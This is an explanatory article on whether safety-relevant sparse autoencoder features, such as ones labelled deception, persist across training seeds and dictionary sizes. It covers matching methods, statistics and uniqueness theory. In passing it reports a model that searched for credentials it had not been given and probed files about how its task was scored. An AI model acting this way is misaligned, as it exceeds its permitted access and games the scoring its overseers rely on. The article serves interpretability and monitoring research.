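# Do safety-relevant sparse autoencoder features persist across training seeds and dictionary sizes?

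## What a sparse autoencoder feature is and why its stability matters

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It reconstructs that activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Many of these directions correspond to concepts a person can name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or adverbs of frequency. SAEs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's inner workings produce its behaviour. They matter to AI safety because some directions appear to represent deception, refusal, harm or a hidden goal, and an overseer who could read these reliably would learn something about the model that its written output might not reveal.

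However, the set of directions depends on the training run. Each run starts from random weights and has a fixed dictionary size, which is the number of directions it can learn. A second run with different starting weights or a larger dictionary can produce a different set. How much we can learn about the model from a direction labelled "deception" therefore depends partly on whether that direction would appear again in another run.

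### From activations to features

Anthropic relied on such labels in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report published with the new model. Its researchers trained an SAE on one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model, and searched it for features matching concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and reward hacking (gaming a task's scoring). They sampled transcripts from the model's training and flagged those on which a feature reached the 99th percentile of a reference set. In one flagged transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature fired while the model searched the file system for files about how its task was scored.

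A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it represents each token as a list of numbers, often thousands of them, called activations. This list, or activation vector, is a point in a space with one dimension per number. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern across the numbers, and an activation vector can contain more or less of that pattern.

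The linear representation hypothesis holds that a model's concepts correspond to such directions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the subject, write it as

$$h(x) \approx \sum_j \rho_j(x)\, w_j$$

where $h(x)$ is the activation vector for an input $x$, $w_j$ is the direction for concept $j$, and $\rho_j(x)$ is the degree to which the input has that property.

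An $n$-dimensional space has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, and a model of human text presumably needs far more concepts than that. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) used small networks and artificial data to show that a network can represent more than $n$ concepts by using directions that are almost at right angles, an arrangement they called superposition. The number of such directions grows exponentially with $n$. Because these directions overlap slightly, the presence of one feature also shifts the readings for its neighbours. This interference does little harm as long as few features are present at once.

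Shi and colleagues give a simple example in which three feature directions lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, so each pair has a cosine of −1/2. If only the first feature is present, with strength $t$, the projections onto the three directions are $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$, and setting the negative ones to zero recovers the feature strengths exactly. If all three features are present with equal strength, they cancel to give a zero activation vector, and no method can distinguish this input from one with no features present.

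The definition of a feature is less settled than the geometry. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and tentatively preferred the last, which defines a feature as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They also remarked that features seemed special partly because the same ones formed reliably across models. Some kind of repeatability was therefore part of the idea before anyone had compared two SAEs of a language model.

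### How an SAE is built

Under superposition a single neuron responds to a mixture of concepts, and an SAE is an attempt to undo the mixing. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the general form, an encoder followed by a decoder:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W^{\text{enc}} x + b^{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W^{\text{dec}} f(x) + b^{\text{dec}}$$

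Here $x$ is now the activation vector itself, with $n$ entries, and $f(x)$ has $m$ entries, one for each latent, where $m$ is usually much larger than $n$. Each latent has an encoder vector (a row of $W^{\text{enc}}$), which determines how strongly it fires, and a decoder vector (a column of $W^{\text{dec}}$), which it adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ in proportion. The function $\sigma$ makes most entries zero. The full set of decoder directions is the dictionary. Training adjusts all the weights to lower a loss of the form

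$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

in which the first term measures the error of the reconstruction and the second penalises the use of many latents at once. Some designs add a further term to revive latents that have stopped firing. No term concerns meaning, or what the language model goes on to do with the activations. If a latent for deception emerges, it does so because it helped to rebuild activations cheaply.

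In a ReLU SAE, $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero and the penalty is the L1 norm, the sum of the latents' activations. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) multiplied each activation in that sum by the length of the latent's decoder vector, because training could otherwise lower the penalty just by shrinking the activations and lengthening the vectors. A TopK SAE needs no penalty because it keeps only the $k$ largest latent activations for each input and sets the rest to zero. It is trained on reconstruction error.

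Templeton and colleagues applied the ReLU design to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model, training dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a given token, and the reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest dictionary, 65% of the latents never fired across a sample of ten million tokens.

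Every one of these projects involves choices, which together make up the SAE's configuration:

- the layer, or the site within a layer, whose activations the SAE rebuilds
- the text that produces those activations, and how much of it
- the architecture, such as ReLU or TopK
- the sparsity, set by $\lambda$ or $k$
- the dictionary size $m$
- the seed, which fixes the random starting weights and sometimes the order of the data

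Researchers can give reasons for most of the choices they make in training a sparse autoencoder. Templeton and colleagues took the middle layer because they expected abstract concepts there, and chose a sparsity coefficient that tended to give interpretable results, though they said they weren't confident it was the best one. Dictionary size is something like the scale of a map, and different purposes may call for different sizes. But nobody has a reason to prefer one seed to another, so if a finding changes with the seed, at least part of it came from chance. The finding could still be true, because the model might contain more features than the dictionary has room for, in which case each run would pick up a different sample of real ones.

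### Labels and steering

A trained SAE yields thousands or millions of numbered latents, which are labeled afterwards. The usual method is to collect the texts that activate a latent most strongly and identify what they have in common. Because there are so many latents, language models do most of this work. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) gave 40 examples for each latent, drawn from both weak and strong activations, to Llama 3.1 70B and asked for a short explanation. They then scored the explanations with two tests. In the "detection" test, a language model is given only the explanation and a mixture of texts, half of which activate the latent, and has to identify that half. In the "fuzzing" test, it judges whether the latent fires on a highlighted token. The average score was 0.72 for dictionaries of about 32,000 latents,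 while guessing on the balanced detection test would give 0.5, so a typical label is informative but leaves out a good deal.

To accept a label for a latent, Templeton and colleagues required that the concept is reliably present when the latent fires (specificity) and that changing the latent's activation changes the model's behaviour in a related way. They had more trouble measuring sensitivity, which is how reliably the latent fires when the concept is present. Sensitivity matters for safety because a latent that fires only on deception could still miss most of it. Even a perfectly specific deception latent would not show that the model deceives, because any model that predicts novels and fraud reports needs some representation of lying. Templeton and colleagues found latents for deception and power-seeking, among others, but cautioned against reading much into their mere existence. For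 the same reason, when Anthropic monitored Claude Mythos Preview, it discarded groups of transcripts in which a feature had fired only because the model was reading about the concept or writing fiction.

Steering tests how a latent affects the model's behaviour. In its simplest form, the experimenter adds a multiple of the latent's decoder direction to the activations at every token and compares the model's output with and without it. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, describe the standard protocol as labelling a latent from its top texts and then steering at a single typical strength, and they show how this can mislead. In the small chat model Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct, they steered a latent labelled "AI self-disclaimer" on the basis of its top texts. Without steering, the model gave such a disclaimer in 87.5% of its answers to questions about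 its identity. Strongly amplifying the latent reduced the rate to zero, although the label implies that it should rise. At half that strength, the model wrote in the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of these samples were fully coherent. On Gemma-2-2B-it, where the text stayed coherent, steering a similar latent in the negative direction replaced the disclaimer with a collective "we".

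Anthropic found a similar gap between label and effect in a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code". In one episode, Claude Mythos Preview had searched for credentials it had not been given. Amplifying the feature made the model stop and refuse. Suppressing it also reduced the searching, because the model then attempted the task by ordinary means. The label described the texts well enough, but nobody could have predicted from it whether either change would increase or reduce the searching.

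Some researchers instead select features by their effect on the model's behaviour. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) used transcoders, relatives of the SAE that imitate a layer's computation instead of reconstructing its activations. It tested for deception by checking whether the model revealed a secret key, and listed 112 "deception features" whose activations, when changed, made the model switch between revealing the key and withholding it. Selecting features this way guarantees that they have some influence on the tested behaviour but gives little evidence of what they represent, since a feature for passwords or brevity might also change the answer. A "deception feature" chosen for its effects could therefore have little in common with one chosen for the texts that activate it most strongly.

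Interpretability methods keep changing. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 bases its analysis of the model's internals on natural language autoencoders, which turn an activation directly into a description in words.

### The hope of a complete inventory

Early on, researchers hoped to do more than find individual features, such as one for deception. In *Interpretability Dreams*, an informal note on the goals of the field, Olah (2023) wrote that safety calls for claims such as "a model will never lie". Ordinary testing cannot support such a claim, because it measures average behaviour on a sample of inputs and the model might lie on inputs outside that sample. Olah suggested that researchers might be able to enumerate over a complete set of features and so make claims about everything the model could do, though he called the idea vague and highly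 speculative. According to Leask and colleagues, early SAE researchers then conjectured that a large enough dictionary might identify a model's "true features".

Suppose an auditor searches such a dictionary, finds no latent connected with lying, and certifies the model. This certification assumes that the dictionary is the single objective decomposition of the model's activations. If a second training run reconstructs the activations equally well with a dictionary that does include a latent for lying, the auditor has learned something about the first run but not much about the model. Paulo and Belrose state this assumption explicitly and test it. For their largest SAE, only 30% of the features were shared between two seeds.

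In general, more than one dictionary of directions may fit the same activations. For example, any vector in a plane can be written as a sum along infinitely many different pairs of directions. Requiring the same directions to account for millions of activations, with only a few in use at a time, might single out one dictionary, but whether that requirement is strong enough depends on the data and the training.

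The inventory would need to be what Leask and colleagues call canonical, which means unique, complete and atomic. A set of units is unique if it has no variants, complete if it contains every feature, and atomic if none of its units divides into smaller ones. To borrow an example from Elhage and colleagues, "cat" and "car" could be atomic units, but a blend of the two could not. Changing the seed tests uniqueness most directly. Changing the dictionary size also bears on completeness and atomicity, because a larger dictionary may contain features that the smaller one lacked, or split units that had looked whole.

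A report of a single deception feature can be true and useful even if the dictionary is neither complete nor atomic. A report that no deception feature fired is more demanding, because it reassures only to the extent that none would have fired in a different dictionary either.

### What it would mean for a feature to persist

Each SAE has its own latents, so Paulo and Belrose use "latent" for the unit and "feature" for the concept it may represent, and ask whether two latents from different SAEs represent the same feature. The answer could depend on whether we compare the latents' directions, the inputs that activate them, their labels or their effects under steering.

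If another SAE learns exactly the same decoder direction, adding the same amount of it to the same activations has the same effect, whatever else is in the dictionary. The latent may still fire on different inputs, because that depends on its encoder vector and bias. In a TopK SAE, it also depends on the rest of the dictionary, because a latent fires only if its activation is among the $k$ largest.

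Latents with different directions can also have similar effects. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found three latents in one Qwen dictionary that each steered what looked like the same content, although their directions were nearly at right angles, with pairwise cosines of −0.02, 0.11 and 0.24. If those latents had come from three separate dictionaries, researchers using a steering test might have mistaken them for one feature.

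Labels are the weakest evidence that a feature persists. A short phrase can describe many different latents, so a search for "deception" in a second dictionary of a million entries will very likely find one that fits. Labels can also differ when the latents match. In Paulo and Belrose's data, one matched pair was explained as "Percent symbols marking numerical values representing proportions or rates" in one seed and as a percentage symbol denoting the proportion of a quantity in the other.

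The kind of persistence that matters depends on the claim. A monitor like Anthropic's has to flag the same transcripts after retraining, but it could use a somewhat different direction to do so. A developer who steers a model away from deception needs steering to have the same effect after retraining. The claim that a model represents deception as a distinct unit depends most on the direction itself, though Shi and colleagues point out that recovering a direction does not by itself establish how the network uses it. The question is therefore whether a safety-relevant latent from one SAE has a counterpart in an SAE with another seed or dictionary size, and whether the two match in the respect that the safety claim relies on.

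## How researchers decide that two autoencoders found the same feature

Latent 4,210 in one dictionary has no special connection with latent 4,210 in another. To show why, Paulo and Belrose imagine shuffling the rows of a trained SAE's encoder matrix and rearranging the columns of its decoder matrix to match. The shuffled SAE computes the same function and has the same features, but comparing latents by number would show almost no agreement with the original. Separate training runs also put latents in arbitrary orders, so researchers first have to work out which latents correspond.

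High agreement between two SAE dictionaries means little until we know that they were initialized with different random seeds. Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models, had started from the same seed. They suspect that another group's success in matching features across the layers of Gemma 2 depended on the shared seed.

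### Nearest neighbours and one-to-one partners

Most measures start from the cosine similarity of two decoder vectors,

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose that two dictionaries, A and B, have three latents each. The table gives invented cosines between their decoder vectors, with those between their encoder vectors in brackets.

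| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, "lying" | 0.90 (0.80) | 0.15 (0.10) | 0.10 (0.05) |
| A2, "fraud" | 0.74 (0.60) | 0.20 (0.25) | 0.05 (0.05) |
| A3, "percentages" | 0.05 (0.00) | 0.10 (0.10) | 0.85 (0.55) |

The simplest measure takes each latent in A, finds its nearest neighbour in B by decoder cosine, and counts a match if the cosine is above 0.7. By this measure all three latents in A have a match, and the mean of their best cosines is 0.83. But "lying" and "fraud" both match B1, which may be a single latent for dishonesty in general. The result also depends on which autoencoder we start from. If we start from B, only two latents have a match, because B2 resembles nothing in A.

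One-to-one matching prevents this double use. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. Here it pairs A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, for a total of 1.95. Pairing "fraud" with B1 instead would lower the total to 1.74. The similarity between "fraud" and its assigned partner is 0.20, far below the threshold, so two of the three latents have a match.

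In real dictionaries, the two methods nearly always produce the same matches. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, compared the sets of latents each method matched and found an overlap of 0.978, where 1 would mean identical sets. Paulo and Belrose also found little difference. Where a latent did have a closer neighbour than its assigned partner, that neighbour had already been assigned to another latent, as with "fraud" above. Such cases barely affect a percentage for the whole dictionary, but they matter to someone asking about a particular fraud latent.

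The Hungarian algorithm is slow for large dictionaries because its running time grows with the cube of the number of latents. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, needed a few hours on a multi-core processor to match dictionaries of 65,536 latents. With cubic growth, matching two dictionaries of 34 million latents, the size of the largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet, would take more than a hundred million times as long. The running time of nearest-neighbour search grows only with the square. Nearest-neighbour search also works unchanged for dictionaries of different sizes, where one-to-one matching must leave some latents unmatched.

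### Checking the encoder as well

A latent's decoder vector alone doesn't determine when it fires, so Paulo and Belrose run the Hungarian algorithm twice, once on the decoder vectors and once on the encoder vectors. They count a feature as shared only if both runs choose the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7. In the example, both runs choose the same three pairs, but the encoder cosine for "percentages" is only 0.55, which leaves "lying" as the only shared feature. Depending on the rule, the same two dictionaries therefore share three, two or one of their three features.

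The gap can be much larger in practice. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits. In one set-up, 48% of latents had a nearest neighbour with similarity above 0.7 in another seed's dictionary, but only 1.7% passed the strict rule. Latents that shared a neighbour may explain some of the difference, but most of it must come from the stricter conditions on the encoder and the pairing. Published percentages based on different rules are therefore not directly comparable.

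When the encoder and decoder matchings give a latent the same partner, that is weak evidence of a shared feature unless both cosines also exceed the threshold, because the best available partner may still be a poor match. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared an SAE trained on 5 million tokens of activations from Gemma-2-2B with one trained on 500 million. The two matchings gave 66.6% of latents the same partner, but only 2.2% also had both cosines above 0.7. In one pair with an average cosine between 0.4 and 0.6, the first latent's label concerned medical topics, particularly cancer, while its partner's concerned mathematical expressions and code.

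This experiment varied the amount of data, so its percentages do not measure seed dependence. The runs also appear to have shared their starting weights, since two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list have the same latent number in both dictionaries.

### A score for the whole dictionary

Counting matches requires a threshold. Song and colleagues avoid one with the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC), which averages the cosines of the best one-to-one pairing. For two dictionaries with $m$ latents each, and decoder vectors $a_i$ and $a'_j$,

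$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{m}\,\max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{|a_i \cdot a'_{\pi(i)}|}{\|a_i\|\,\|a'_{\pi(i)}\|}$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all one-to-one pairings. The example scores (0.90 + 0.20 + 0.85)/3 = 0.65. The absolute value makes a direction and its exact opposite count as perfect agreement. That is generous for SAEs whose latents take only positive values, since a latent that pushes activations one way and a latent that pushes them the other way have opposite effects.

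Song and colleagues report that two or three runs give a stable estimate of the average PW-MCC for a configuration. But the average can hide large differences between latents. In a TopK SAE for the small language model Pythia-160M, pairs of latents that fired fewer than about 2.4 times per million tokens had a mean cosine of 0.51, with a standard deviation of 0.28. The pairs that fired most often had a mean of 0.96. A good average for the dictionary is therefore weak evidence that a rarely firing latent is stable.

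### How many seeds a claim about one latent needs

Gerasimov and colleagues score each latent separately. They train $N+1$ SAEs that differ only in their seed, choose one as the anchor, and count how many of the other $N$ contain a match for each of its latents. With $d_i$ for the anchor's decoder vector and $d_j^{(k)}$ for the vectors in retrained SAE number $k$, the estimated reappearance probability is

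$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left\{\max_j \cos\big(d_i, d_j^{(k)}\big) \ge 0.7\right\}$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if $\hat p_i$ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. Because $\hat p_i$ is a nearest-neighbour measure on decoder vectors, all three latents in the example would score 1 out of 1, even "fraud".

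One retraining obviously can't establish a probability. If a latent's true reappearance probability is $p$, the chance that it is absent from all of $n$ retrained SAEs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound on $p$:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 20 is close to 3, and it is accurate when $n$ is above about ten. The same reasoning gives a lower bound for a latent that reappears every time.

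| Retrained SAEs | Absent from all: $p$ could be as high as | Present in all: $p$ could be as low as |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% |
| 2 | 78% | 22% |
| 4 | 53% | 47% |
| 8 | 31% | 69% |
| 59 | 5% | 95% |
| 95 | 3% | 97% |

Gerasimov and colleagues can make claims about individual latents because their main experiment includes 95 retrained SAEs. Most studies have too few to do this. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, call a latent stable if it has a match in both of two other seeds, which is compatible with a reappearance probability of only 22%. The errors partly average out when they study thousands of latents together, but not when a study concerns a single latent, such as one for deception.

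The bounds assume that the researcher picked the latent before looking at the counts. Someone who searches 16,000 latents for those that never reappeared will find some that failed to reappear only by chance. Safety researchers usually find a latent by its label in one SAE and only then retrain, which would satisfy this assumption.

Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues each trained their SAEs on the same activations in the same order, so their results only show the effect of changing the starting weights. Lim and colleagues think the shared data makes SAEs from different seeds easier to match. Retraining with shuffled data as well might reproduce fewer latents.

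### What a cosine of 0.7 means

A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. If both vectors have length 1, the second has a component of length 0.7 along the first and one of length 0.71 at right angles to it. Two latents can therefore count as matched even when the component at right angles is slightly larger than the shared one.

The cosine similarity threshold is partly a convention. Leask and colleagues chose 0.7 for their GPT-2 SAEs after comparing cosine similarity with how inserting a latent from a larger SAE into a smaller one affected reconstruction. They used 0.4 for Gemma Scope. Other researchers adopted 0.7, and some evidence supports a cutoff near that value. *Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal*, an early work on SAEs, compared dictionaries with a larger one and found that the best cosines clustered near 0.3 and near 1. Paulo and Belrose also saw two clusters.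 The average cosine was 0.72 where their encoder and decoder matchings agreed and 0.33 where they disagreed.

Explanations of matched latents also differ more at lower cosines. Song and colleagues had a language model rate the similarity of the two explanations in each matched pair from 1 to 10. Pairs with cosines above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and those between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1. The bands are too wide, and the 20 pairs sampled from each too few, to distinguish 0.7 from 0.6. Moving the threshold changes how many latents count as stable, although Gerasimov and colleagues found that it did not change the ranking of the SAE designs they compared.

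Luck can't explain a match at a cosine of 0.7, or about 46 degrees, in a space with hundreds of dimensions, even though the two directions may be some way from identical. The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. In 512 dimensions, its average absolute value is about 0.035, as Jedryszek and Crook note, and 0.7 is nearly 16 standard deviations from zero. Picking the best of many candidates raises the cosine expected by chance, but not by much. The nearest of 8,192 random directions in 512 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.17.

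### Comparing scores with a random dictionary

Average cosine similarities are harder to interpret than single matches, because a feature's best match has a cosine well above zero even in a random dictionary. An average of 0.3 might reflect some shared structure or none, depending on the number of dimensions. Several 2026 papers therefore report a baseline for random dictionaries of the same size.

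In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu calculated this baseline, the mean best cosine between random dictionaries, from the statistics of the largest of many random cosines. The formula agrees with simulated dictionaries to within 0.03%. Liu then trained SAEs on the 128-dimensional activations of a small transformer for arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction error stopped improving by epoch 20 (20 passes through the data), when dictionaries from different seeds were still no more alike than random ones. Their mean best cosine kept rising for more than a thousand epochs and levelled off at 0.73, or 2.44 times the random baseline.

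*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* describes the same pattern when the computing budget is small and the SAE trains on a stored set of activations. Reconstruction can appear to have converged while decoder similarity is still within 1.5% of the random baseline. Longer training makes the decoders more similar, but agreement in what the latents do lags behind. These findings show that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that another run would find the same features. They come from short or small training runs, so they don't imply that similarity between well-trained SAEs is near chance.

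A higher multiple of the random baseline doesn't always mean a higher cosine similarity, because the baseline is lower when activations have more dimensions. Liu reports that SAEs for a late layer of Pythia-410M reached 4.3 to 4.7 times random, compared with 2.44 for the arithmetic model. But the Pythia activations have 1,024 dimensions, so the baseline for a dictionary of ten thousand latents would be only about 0.12. Multiplying that by 4.5 gives a cosine of roughly 0.55, which is lower than the arithmetic model's.

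A score can also rise for reasons unrelated to the language model. Liu reset latents that had stopped firing, which is a common repair during training. The mean best cosine between seeds jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10, which would have suggested excellent agreement, but it later fell below that of SAEs trained without resets.

As a different baseline, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable latents fell sharply over a wide range of thresholds. Automatically generated explanations of these latents could still score highly, so a high score did not show that the underlying model had learned anything.

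### Whether matched latents do the same thing

Lim and colleagues measured neighbour crowding as the average cosine between a latent's decoder vector and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. They found that crowded latents reappeared more often. But a latent in a crowded region could be matched simply because many directions were nearby, so they tested their matches in two ways.

They first rotated one whole dictionary at random. This preserves the angles between its vectors, and hence their crowding, but destroys any correspondence with the other dictionary. After the rotation, no latent had a match above 0.7. However, two dictionaries' vectors may gather in the same regions even without shared features, because both dictionaries learn from the same activations, which vary more in some directions than in others. The rotation removes this overlap too.

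The second test addresses this by comparing when the latents fire. For each stable latent in SAEs for Pythia-70M, Lim and colleagues correlated its activations with those of its match over 1.3 million held-out tokens. The median correlation was 0.90. For the second-best match in the other dictionary, the median was at most 0.03, although that latent was trained on the same activations. In the most crowded tenth of latents, where confusion with a neighbour seemed most likely, the median for true matches was 0.95.

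This is good evidence that latents passing the cosine test in several seeds usually fire together. Lim and colleagues calculated the correlation only for these stable latents, so the evidence doesn't cover the ones that failed. Some pairs with a cosine of 0.6 might also fire on nearly the same tokens, which could be enough for a monitor.

Two latents can also fire together without having the same effect on the model. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested effects directly, though in image models. Li removed one latent's contribution from a layer and recorded how the model's output changed, then did the same with its one-to-one match from another seed. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and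 dictionary size.

Li found that low cosines predicted failure more reliably than high cosines predicted success. None of the 3,814 pairs with at least one cosine at 0.7 or below passed, but in the worst setting, 208 of the 512 pairs with both cosines above 0.7 failed. As a check, Li copied an SAE and shuffled its encoder vectors while leaving the decoder vectors in place. Every latent then had a partner with a decoder cosine of exactly 1, but all 640 tested pairs failed.

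Li's formula for the mismatch at the edited layer explains why 0.7 is such a lenient standard:

$$\text{error} = 1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

Here $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ is the cosine between the two latents' activations across all tokens, and $r$ is the overall size of the second latent's activations divided by that of the first. For given $c$ and $\rho$, the error has a minimum of $1 - (c\rho)^2$, reached when $r = c\rho$. If $c$ is 0.7, the error is at least 0.51, even if the two latents fire on the same tokens in the same proportions. To meet Li's limit of 0.25, $c\rho$ must be at least 0.87. If $\rho$ is 0.9, $c$ must then be at least 0.96, which means the decoder directions can be at most about 16 degrees apart.

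Li chose the limit of 0.25, and a rough monitor may not need such precision. But anyone with a second SAE can calculate this error from the two latents' activations, without running the rest of the model. In Li's main comparison, the error correctly predicted the full test's outcome for at least 98.7% of pairs in every setting. Calculating it alongside the cosine for a single latent labelled "deception" would take little extra computation.

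## When theory says a dictionary should be unique, and tests on synthetic data

Two dictionaries can rebuild the same activations perfectly without sharing a single latent. In a four-dimensional space, let the first dictionary consist of the coordinate axes $e_1$ to $e_4$, and the second of these vectors, which form a Hadamard basis:

$$h_1 = \tfrac12(1,1,1,1),\quad h_2 = \tfrac12(1,1,-1,-1),\quad h_3 = \tfrac12(1,-1,1,-1),\quad h_4 = \tfrac12(1,-1,-1,1)$$

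In each dictionary, the four vectors have length 1 and lie at right angles to one another. The cosine between any axis and any $h$ is 1/2 or −1/2. No pair reaches the 0.7 threshold, so a matching test finds no matches. Yet both dictionaries span the whole space, so each can reconstruct every activation exactly.

Only sparsity can favour one dictionary over the other. The activation (3, 1, 0, 0) needs two latents from the first dictionary but four from the second, because it equals $2h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 + h_4$. If a model's activations always combine two axes in varying proportions, an SAE that may use only two latents at a time has to learn the axes. This advantage disappears when the proportions are equal. The activation (1, 1, 0, 0) equals $h_1 + h_2$, so it needs two latents from either dictionary, and the same is true of every other pair of axes if coefficients may be negative. An SAE's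 latents usually can't be negative, but three of the six pairs still need only two latents from either dictionary. Whether a dictionary is unique therefore depends on how varied the data is as well as on the directions.

### The uniqueness theorem

Mathematicians studied this problem before anyone applied SAEs to language models. Their results rest on the spark condition. Let $A$ be a matrix whose $m$ columns are the dictionary's directions in $n$ dimensions, and call a list of latent activations $k$-sparse if at most $k$ of them are nonzero. $A$ satisfies the spark condition at sparsity $k$ if, for all $k$-sparse $f$ and $f'$,

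$$Af = Af' \implies f = f'$$

The condition means that no activation can be built from at most $k$ latents in more than one way. This is equivalent to requiring any $2k$ columns to be linearly independent, because $f - f'$ can involve up to $2k$ of them. Three columns in one plane break the condition for any $k$ above 1.

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that the spark condition and sufficiently varied data guarantee a unique dictionary. They constructed a set of $N = k\binom{m}{k}^2$ sparse codes $f_1, \dots, f_N$ with the following property. If $A$ satisfies the spark condition, and a rival dictionary $B$ with $m$ columns reproduces the same activations from $k$-sparse codes $g_i$, then

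$$Af_i = Bg_i \ \text{ for all } i \implies A = BPD$$

where $P$ reorders the columns and $D$ rescales them. Any method that reconstructs these activations with at most $k$ latents each must therefore find the same directions. Nobody has to assume that $B$ satisfies the spark condition.

The case $k = 1$ shows how the argument works. Each activation is a multiple of one column of $A$, and it must also be a multiple of one column of the rival dictionary $B$. So every column of $A$ is parallel to some column of $B$. Two columns of $A$ can't be parallel to the same column of $B$, since they would then be parallel to each other, which the spark condition forbids. Both dictionaries have $m$ columns, so the columns pair off one to one. For larger $k$, the proof compares the subspaces spanned by sets of $k$ columns.

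The number of samples in the theorem grows very quickly with the number of directions and how many are active at a time. Hillar and Sommer show that fewer samples suffice if the codes are random: $\frac{k+1}{\beta}\binom{m}{k}$ are enough with a probability of at least $1-\beta$. For 16 directions with three active at a time, that is 44,800 samples for a probability of 95%. But an SAE with 16,384 latents and 64 active at a time has about $10^{180}$ possible sets of active latents, and no collection of text could cover them. The theorem gives a sufficient number, not a necessary one, so a real dictionary could still be unique with far less data, but we can't use the theorem to show it.

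Real reconstructions also contain errors. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) proved that when these errors are small, the error in the recovered directions grows at most in proportion to them. The guarantee also applies to learned dictionaries that are too large, but when $k$ is above 1, the learned dictionary must have fewer than twice as many columns as the true one. With 80 true directions and 100 learned ones, the guarantee covers at most 60 of the 80.

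### What a TopK SAE would have to satisfy

Song and colleagues used Hillar and Sommer's theorem to ask when two TopK SAEs must learn the same dictionary. They give three conditions that are sufficient together:

- Each SAE uses at most $k$ latents per activation.
- Each reconstructs the data almost without error, and the data include the theorem's set of varied activations.
- Each passes a round trip: decoding any $k$-sparse code and encoding the result returns the original code.

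The round-trip condition implies the spark condition. If two different $k$-sparse codes decoded to the same activation, the encoder would give a single output for that activation and so could recover at most one of them.

The first condition holds by construction. Researchers can measure the reconstruction error, though it is rarely close to zero. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 64 active latents on GPT-2, the reconstructions missed about 11% of the variance. Researchers can also test the round trip on a sample of codes, but not on all of them.

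Testing the spark condition is no easier, since deciding whether a given matrix satisfies it is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known. Garfinkle and Hillar show that almost every matrix satisfies it if $n$ is at least $2k$. For 64 active latents, this requires 128 dimensions, and GPT-2 has 768. But "almost every" refers to matrices with random entries, and a trained model may well arrange related concepts less randomly.

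Nobody can check whether the data contain enough combinations of features, because that requires knowing the true features, which the SAE is supposed to find. Song and colleagues therefore treat high agreement on real activations as evidence of approximate consistency, not a guarantee.

### Why training can miss the unique dictionary

Even if only one dictionary is optimal, training may not find it, because the SAE's loss is not convex and different starting weights can lead to different solutions. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) analysed an approximation to the loss for very sparse features. As long as the same latents fire for the same features, this approximation is convex in the decoder weights when the encoder is fixed and in the encoder weights when the decoder is fixed, but not in both together.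 Its shape changes when a latent starts or stops firing for a feature.

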